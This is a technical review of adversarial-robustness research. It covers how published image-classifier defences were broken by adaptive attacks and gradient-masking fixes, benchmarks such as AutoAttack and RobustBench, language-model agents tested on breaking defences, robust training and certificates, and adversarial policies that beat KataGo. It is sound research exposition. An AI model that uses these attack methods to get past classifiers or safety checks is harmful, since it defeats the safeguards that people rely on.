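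A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training was easier to fool than one that used adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate training examples, and the encoding had weakened that attack. The network therefore learned to resist only the weak version.

### The 2020 re-examination

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and at least partly broke all thirteen. The designers of twelve of them confirmed the results.

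The table shows how accurate some of these defences were on CIFAR-10 under attack. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels, or about 2.5 for the ensemble of varied networks.

| Defence | As first reported | After re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training: keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes: several networks answer different yes-or-no questions | 57% | under 5% |
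| Ensemble diversity: several networks learn to differ on the wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference: averages the answers for blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training: deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version: one detector checks the label that a classifier gives | 30% | 11% |
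| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version: the detectors choose the label themselves | 55% | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. The code for the error-correcting defence took the logarithm of an exponential. This changes nothing in exact mathematics, but on a computer it made the gradient unstable, and removing the step was a large part of the attack. k-Winners Take All was designed to destroy the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image to recover its general direction.

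Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder case. Its designers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. But the attack used to test it had the wrong goal. To get past the first version, an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label the classifier has given. The designers' attack kept trying to raise the score of whichever wrong label's detector was highest, so it used part of its limited perturbation on a detector that did not need to be fooled.

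### Why the errors recurred

Defenders naturally begin by testing against the attacks they know. The follow-up on distillation added a test against the fast gradient sign method, and distillation again appeared to protect the model because it masked the gradient for that attack too. Later designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks that had broken earlier ones, but did not redesign those attacks for the new defences. Tramèr and colleagues think this happened partly because papers on broken defences usually described only the final, successful attack, not how its inventors arrived at it.

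Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and the defender cannot estimate how much further a better attack would lower the model's accuracy.

The ensemble diversity defence shows how misleading a single accuracy figure can be. Its designers reported 48% accuracy against attacks of ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps reduced it further, to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Adding more steps made no difference, which would normally suggest that the search had found every successful attack. But repeating the attack three times from random starting points lowered accuracy to 7%, a different kind of attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to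 zero.

Athalye and colleagues suspect masking if a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, if random sampling finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or if allowing a larger change does not help the attacker. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image.

Designers have sometimes misread these signs. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by half the full range, and cited the falling accuracy as evidence against masking. But such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. A classifier has to give all the squares one label, so with ten equally common classes it cannot be right more than 10% of the time. The other 30 or so percentage points must have come from the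 attack failing to find changes that would fool the classifier. These checks can expose a poor test, but a defence that passes them may still be weak, as asymmetrical adversarial training was.

### Standard attacks and public rankings

One remedy is to take the choice of attack away from the defence's designer. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. One of the four doesn't use gradients, which helps against gradient masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review that also presents its own testing software, reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The public ranking RobustBench then made AutoAttack the common test.

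AutoAttack is much better than the tests it replaced, but it does not adapt to the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with their own hand-made attacks on four defences that had been tested with both. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

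A public ranking with a fixed set of attacks also encourages developers to do well against those attacks. Talluri cites a later method that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack. The models did worse than random guessing against the kind of attack that hurt each one most, even where their average results had improved.

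### Testing the attacks

If a defender's evidence is a failed attack, the quality of the attack software matters as much as the defence. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) audited 102 attacks on nine networks, giving every attack the same budget of computations. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful perturbations found by any of the attacks, with 100% for a perfect match.

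One of the strongest methods, APGD, which AutoAttack also uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Such differences often came from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A defender who happened to pick the second library could report a robust model without having made any mistake in the defence itself. The audit can identify poor software, but it compares attacks only with the best in the pool, so it cannot detect errors that all 102 attacks miss.

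Other researchers have tried to automate the design of attacks. Talluri summarises a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which language models try to break published defences. The best agent broke 75% of the defences that had been rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 13% of those in their original research code. Another model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Newer models may do better. Even a low success rate could help defenders, since a successful attack is easy to check and a designer could run such an agent before publishing. If the agent failed, that would be no stronger evidence of security than any other failed attack.

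Gradient masking has continued to mislead people since these tools appeared. Talluri reports that in 2025 researchers broke defences that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to clean pictures before classifying them. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and sampled too few of its random choices. Tests of the cleaning and randomised defences of 2018 had similar flaws. Another group found in 2025 that TRADES, an established form of robust training, can mask gradients under some settings.

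### Defences that survived

These studies do not show that every defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas rather than sampling them at random, and said that some of the techniques might have merit. ME-Net, for example, seems to have had a small effect. Its underlying network, trained on pictures with missing pixels, kept about 10% accuracy under direct attack even without the cleaning step. The second version of asymmetrical adversarial training kept 37%, and running the attack for longer with more restarts lowered this by only about one percentage point. Both results were below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

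In the 2018 group, Defense-GAN, which also cleans images with a generative model, kept 55% accuracy on digits. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the cleaning step being imperfect, which made their attack less effective. They expected the defence to fail completely if that step worked perfectly.

Only two of the nine defences in that group performed roughly as well as their designers had claimed when re-examined, and both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8 grey levels. For the other, cascade adversarial training, the claimed accuracy was only 16%. Athalye and colleagues had left out two other defences from the same conference because they came with mathematical proofs, which a better attack cannot overturn within the limits the proofs cover.

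## What robust training and certificates give and cost

The proofs that Athalye and colleagues left out are *certificates*, mathematical guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's output on a given input. Both certificates and adversarial training work within their stated limits, but they need more computing and data and often reduce accuracy.

### Training on the worst case

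Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* replaces each image with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the perturbation. S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those that change each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels. This is a *minimax* problem, because the attacker maximises the same quantity that the developer minimises. If the developer could bring this maximum loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network, whatever the attacker's search method.

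One training step on CIFAR-10 photographs runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack the images with projected gradient descent from a random start, taking seven steps of 2 grey levels within the bound of 8.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

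The altered images keep their original labels, so a picture of a dog that the network now classifies as a cat is still labeled a dog. The attack is computed again for each batch using the updated weights, so the network learns to resist new examples rather than a fixed set. Each step requires seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times the computation of an ordinary step.

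The third step treats the attacked images as if they would still be the worst ones after the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

They also checked whether the attack came close to the worst case. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and this conjecture has held up fairly well. Their own strongest attack left the CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% accuracy, and the method's entry in the public ranking scored 44.04% in the later AutoAttack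 tests.

Robust training fails if the attack in the second step is weak. With the one-step fast gradient sign method and a large bound, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples that method produces but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be larger than ordinary training requires, because a boundary that avoids a box around every training image has to bend more than one that only separates the images. The smallest digit classifiers learned with ordinary training but gave every image the same label with robust training.

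### How far robust accuracy has come

The table gives the standings for attackers who may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 or 4 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench as of April 2026, and the ImageNet figures come from a March 2025 list of the models RobustBench offers for download.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
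| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, the 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 from 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, best model on the list | 78.62% | 59.68% |

In 2017, an attacker could find a working perturbation for about half of the CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. Against the best entry, the attacker succeeds on about one in five. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can choose the starting image would still need only about five tries on average.

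The best ImageNet model on the list, described in *MIMIR* (2023), first learns to fill in hidden parts of attacked pictures. A larger gain came from size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large network, trained on more than a billion web images, beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. This network is not on the list, but the best earlier model there had 59.56%, so the new figure would be about 71%.

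Adaptive attacks have lowered some scores even at the top of the ranking. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry adds an operation to the first-placed network and scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been the record. An attack that took the added operation into account lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the first-placed network's score. Another RobustBench entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

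The network in first place comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the amount and quality of training data, then fitted curves to the results. Earlier record holders had used their computing power inefficiently, and a better balance of network size and data beat the old record with 20% less computing power in training. But the curves also predicted that robust accuracy would rise ever more slowly and level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that scaling alone could not practically improve much on their result.

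They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small test they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some permitted perturbations change a 32 by 32 pixel image so much that it no longer matches its label. Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault of the benchmark, which counts an answer as wrong even if most people would give it.

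As of April 2026, no later entry had ranked above the 2024 network. That fits the forecast, but the ranking has no entries from 2025 or 2026, so the reason may be that researchers have stopped submitting.

### Why robust training needs more data

The best CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) offers a reason robustness might need so many. It studies an artificial task in which every input is a list of d numbers. In the simplest version, the numbers in one class vary around a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and those in the other class vary around the same pattern with the signs flipped.

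Suppose d is 150,528 and the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 10, which hides the pattern in any single number. A learner that has seen only one example can still use it as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input from the same class, the pattern contributes about 150,000 to the score and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 39,000, so the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time.

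Suppose an attacker moves each number by 0.25, a fortieth of the noise. The learner's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 8, so the attack shifts the score by 0.25 × 8 × 150,528, or about 300,000. This is twice the pattern's contribution, so accuracy drops almost to zero. If the learner instead averages ten examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The same attack then shifts the score by about 100,000, and accuracy under attack is above 99.99%.

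Small errors that cancel on a random input add up under attack, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Schmidt and colleagues studied a task with about as much noise as it can have while one training example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. They proved that the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. No learning method can do much better on this task.

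Photographs are not drawn from such a model, but the RobustBench entries also suggest that more training data improves robust accuracy. One group trained the same network design with and without extra images, and got 65.87% robust accuracy with them and 57.14% without. For a smaller design, one entry trained with a million synthetic images reached 60.73%, and a later one trained with 20 million from a better image generator reached 67.31%, although the training methods also differed in other ways.

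Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, found a further reason, which is that adversarial training can leave gaps between training images. It makes the network correct within a distance ε of each training image, but an attacker starts from a new image. If a class lies along a curve and two neighbouring training points on it are a distance s apart, then halfway between them the balls of radius ε around those points reach only √(ε² − s²/4) from the curve. The training does not constrain the network's answers beyond that. The developer can narrow the gap only by adding more points. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point needs far fewer, because the training point nearest to any place near the curve usually belongs to the right class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this for idealised data and supported it with experiments on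 artificial data and handwritten digits.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In the 2019 ImageNet results, robust training lowered a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by 14 percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) used another artificial task to argue that some such loss is unavoidable. In that task, one feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while many other features are only weakly related to the label.

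Suppose a classifier must tell two classes apart using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other in 95% of examples. The weak features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each averages 0.03 in the first class and −0.03 in the second. Their sum averages 300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse these averages, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

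The theorem limits the robust accuracy of any classifier on this task to at most 19δ, where δ is the share of ordinary inputs the classifier gets wrong and 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that real photographs also contain patterns that are useful but easy to reverse.

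*A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) disputes that this trade-off applies to standard image collections. In the artificial task, the attacker can make one class look like the other. In CIFAR-10, even the closest photographs with different labels differ by more than 50 grey levels in at least one pixel value, far more than an attacker can cover by changing each value by at most 8. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on the images in the collection must therefore exist. The paper attributes the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find it.

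Training may be unable to find such a classifier, even though one exists. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) cites a proof by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić that any method of training a network of fixed design must allow for inputs on which the network is either inaccurate or unstable. According to the title of their paper, stable networks do exist.

Robust training now causes a smaller loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2017 method was 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the ranking's ordinary network, while the best robust entry is only 1.1 points behind. An entry that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one even reaches 95.19% on unaltered images, and 69.71% under attack. This comparison understates the loss, because the ordinary network in the ranking is fairly small and the best ordinary classifiers now get almost every CIFAR-10 image right. A developer who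 chooses robustness probably still gives up some accuracy, and also needs a much larger network and far more data.

### Proving that no attack exists

Attacks can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy. A verifier tries to give a lower limit by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer.

Most image networks contain many units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A simple example is a network with a single input x between −1 and 1, two such units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. A verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 by checking two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and the network outputs x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the network outputs −x, which is also at most 1.

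Within each case the network is linear and easy to check, but the number of cases can double with every unit. A network with 300 units could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. A good verifier rules out large groups of cases at once. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced one of the first practical verifiers, but it also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids this growth on the hardest networks.

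Tracking the range of values each unit can output takes less computation than splitting the network into cases. Each of the two units above outputs between 0 and 1, so their sum must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because the calculation leaves out that the two units are never on together. In a deep network, the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Current verifiers combine the two methods, computing ranges first and splitting a unit into its two cases only where the ranges are too wide.

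Katz and colleagues verified networks meant for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, particularly if the developer trained them to be easy to verify. Even these networks are a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model.

Training a network to be verifiable greatly reduces its accuracy. RobustBench includes a small, five-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way. It classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and its designers could prove that 32.24% of images are safe from any change of up to 8 grey levels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The top-ranked network has more than twice the measured robustness, but nobody has a comparable lower limit for it.

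### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* classifies many copies of an input image, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, without looking inside the network. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the method's exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. Suppose the attacker moves the image forward a distance r in some direction. Points ahead of the image become more likely to appear as noisy copies and points behind it less likely, with a greater proportional loss the further back a point lies. Label A therefore loses the most probability if its region is everything behind a flat boundary, and B gains the most if its region is everything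 ahead of another flat boundary.

As in the linear case that Ford and colleagues studied, only the part of the noise along this direction matters, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ the reverse calculation. In the worst case, A's boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the original image. After the attack it is closer by r, so A's probability has fallen to

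Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, B's probability has risen to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)

Label A stays ahead as long as the first is larger, which means that

Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

Solving for r gives the radius within which the answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, pA = 0.99, and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Ford and colleagues' formula predicts the same distance for an ordinary network with a 1% error rate under this noise. For the smoothed classifier, this distance is guaranteed whatever the shape of the network's regions.

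Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the developer estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the developer can say with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies of a single image, all with the same label.

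The noise also makes pictures harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, it typically changes each value by 127 grey levels. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier got 57% of images right at this noise level, and 37% were both right and certified to a radius of 1. Carlini and colleagues (2022) later removed the noise with a diffusion model before using a strong ordinary classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet images to a radius of 0.5.

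### Why the guarantee shrinks in larger images

A radius of 1.16 limits the overall length of the perturbation. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image equally can change each by at most 1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is about 0.8 of a grey level. The radius of 0.5 allows a third of a grey level. Adversarial training on ImageNet aims to resist changes of up to 4 grey levels per value, but without any guarantee.

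A developer could try to make up the difference by adding more noise. Guaranteeing a prediction against changes of up to 8 grey levels in every value requires a radius of 8√n grey levels, where n is the number of values. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the noise then needs a standard deviation of 8√n / 2.33 grey levels.

| Image | Values (n) | Noise needed, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 191 |
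| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,334 |

The scale has only 256 levels, so noise of 1,334 would wipe out the picture, and no classifier could reach 99% on the noisy copies.

Other kinds of noise have the same problem. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum et al., 2020) proved that for any noise distribution that protects every possible classifier against a fixed change per value, the typical noise on nearly all values must grow at least in proportion to √n. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) gave a matching result for a wide class of noise distributions, showing that the largest per-value change that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

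These proofs apply to certificates that use only the label probabilities and assume nothing else about the network. A verifier that examines the weights could in principle prove more, but the number of cases it must check grows. For a limit on overall length, the smoothing formula does not contain n, so there is no penalty for larger n.

### Changes outside the written bound

Adversarial training and certificates both start from S, the specified set of perturbations. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, the limit used in training. Its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that limit. Gilmer and colleagues fooled the same classifier with random lines.

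Changing the type of limit on a perturbation can reduce accuracy as much as exceeding the limit. Mądry and colleagues reported that this classifier also resisted perturbations limited by overall length, even quite long ones. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite later tests by Schott and colleagues in which its accuracy dropped to 35% under a limit on length and to 0% under a limit on the number of pixels changed. Schott and colleagues' own defence was 80% accurate under the limit on length but only 8% accurate under a limit on how much each pixel could change.

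Schott and colleagues described the older classifier as overfitted to one kind of change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagreed, arguing that it had learned exactly what its designers asked for and that no boundary can in general be the best for every kind of limit. They proved the second point with two nested spheres like those of Gilmer and colleagues. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against attackers limited by the length of their change is a sphere halfway between the two, 0.15 from each. The best boundary against attackers limited in how much they change each value comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. Their formula puts it only 0.033 above the inner sphere's pole. A network that learned this second boundary perfectly would have less than a quarter of the first boundary's protection against attackers limited by length, and the fraction shrinks roughly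 as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

When an image has been changed by more than the certified radius, certificates can even mislead users who take a large radius as a sign that the image is genuine. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large but smooth changes to images, such as gentle shifts in colour, that left the content easy to recognise. Certified classifiers gave these images wrong labels along with large certified radii. The certificates were still valid, because every image close to the altered one got the same wrong label.

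Robust training can also make a network worse at handling changes that no attacker chose. *RobustBench* compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three robust ones on 1,000 photographs covered in heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the robust ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case. The foggy photographs come from a collection that also includes other kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, and adversarial training helps on average across them.

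The broadest test so far, *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models against attacks from six threat models they had not been trained for, and on images that differed in kind from their training data. Robustness dropped severely. But robustness outside the training bound usually rose roughly linearly with robustness within it, so progress on the standard benchmark partly carries over. *OODRobustBench* extended that line to predict that existing methods were unlikely to become highly robust to unforeseen attacks, however well they did on the usual ones, and further tests supported the prediction.

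## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Attacks on machine learning might succeed only because the models are not yet good enough. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat simulated humanoid robots by making them perform badly, but those robots were below human level to begin with. Go is a better test of this explanation because the best Go programs play far better than any person.

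In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Touching stones of the same colour form a group. A player who occupies every empty point next to an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board.

An attacker playing Go against a program has little control over the program's input. On each turn, they can place one stone on one of at most 361 points, or pass. Every stone is visible, and the program places about half of them itself. But Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so over a whole game the attacker can still steer towards positions the program has never encountered.

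There were good reasons to expect Go programs to cope with attackers who choose their inputs. The programs learn by *self-play*, playing huge numbers of games against themselves, so they always train against an opponent that is trying to win. In idealised versions of self-play, the program provably learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### An opponent trained against a frozen program

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo searches possible continuations before it moves, and the amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and above about 128 visits it is superhuman.

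In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, so the attack fell between white-box and black-box. The adversary started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with weak early versions of KataGo. They moved to stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose, then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

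The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass early, and the adversary lost every game. They trained a new adversary against this patched version, and it learned a different attack that also worked on the unpatched program.

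| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training this adversary used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

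The adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then builds a wall around the ring, trapping it between the small group and the wall. KataGo can usually save the ring easily by capturing the small group, which leaves empty points next to the ring. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last empty points and captures the whole ring, which is often enough to decide the game.

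For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays poorly against anyone else. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves there, which may have hurt its play a little.

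People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned it from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The adversary, trained only on KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the best human players almost never beat. Human players have since used the attack against several other programs.

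### Three defences

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against them at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

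In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two other defences and a longer run of this one. In the table, an attack's compute includes the compute used for any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's win rate (visits per move) | Attack's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 6% |
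| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

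*Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the research, describes a new "gift" attack, in which the adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, so the adversary keeps a group it had seemed certain to lose. KataGo's network receives the list of moves forbidden by this rule as part of its input, so missing information does not explain the mistake.

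In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack no longer won any of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary against the May network for 293 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor), about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo. The retrained adversary achieved the 75% and 56% win rates in the table. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began to release in May.

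The second defence was meant to anticipate new attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained a 2022 version of KataGo against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, a far higher share than in Wu's fix. In each round it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary at 256 visits. The next adversary then found another version of the ring that differed in size, position or the stones inside it. KataGo's network had to learn to counter each version separately, whereas a person who can counter one can almost certainly counter them all.

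The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. This attack took a lot of compute by comparison. Even without counting the original adversary's training, it used about 73% as much compute as training the program it defeated, though that program had received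 very little training by KataGo's standards.

This result makes self-play a more likely cause, since all these programs trained that way. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter attacks on a ring of stones, because neither side has learned that such attacks would work.

A reader's comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that some more training would remove, or that there might be a new exploit after every fix. The results up to 2024 fit the second possibility better, although almost all the exploits were variants of a single mistake. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Over the nine rounds, learning to stop the attacks took 282 GPU-days, while finding them took 5,114, so a way to find attacks with less compute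 would help the defender most. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one method, MADRID, which searches for situations where a program fails and doesn't require training an adversary.

### How far more search helps

A program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, so an obvious remedy is to have KataGo search more before each move, and this does reduce its losses. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

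But the improvement is slow against the stronger attacks. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, about 2,400 times as much, lowered the original adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last winnable position, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

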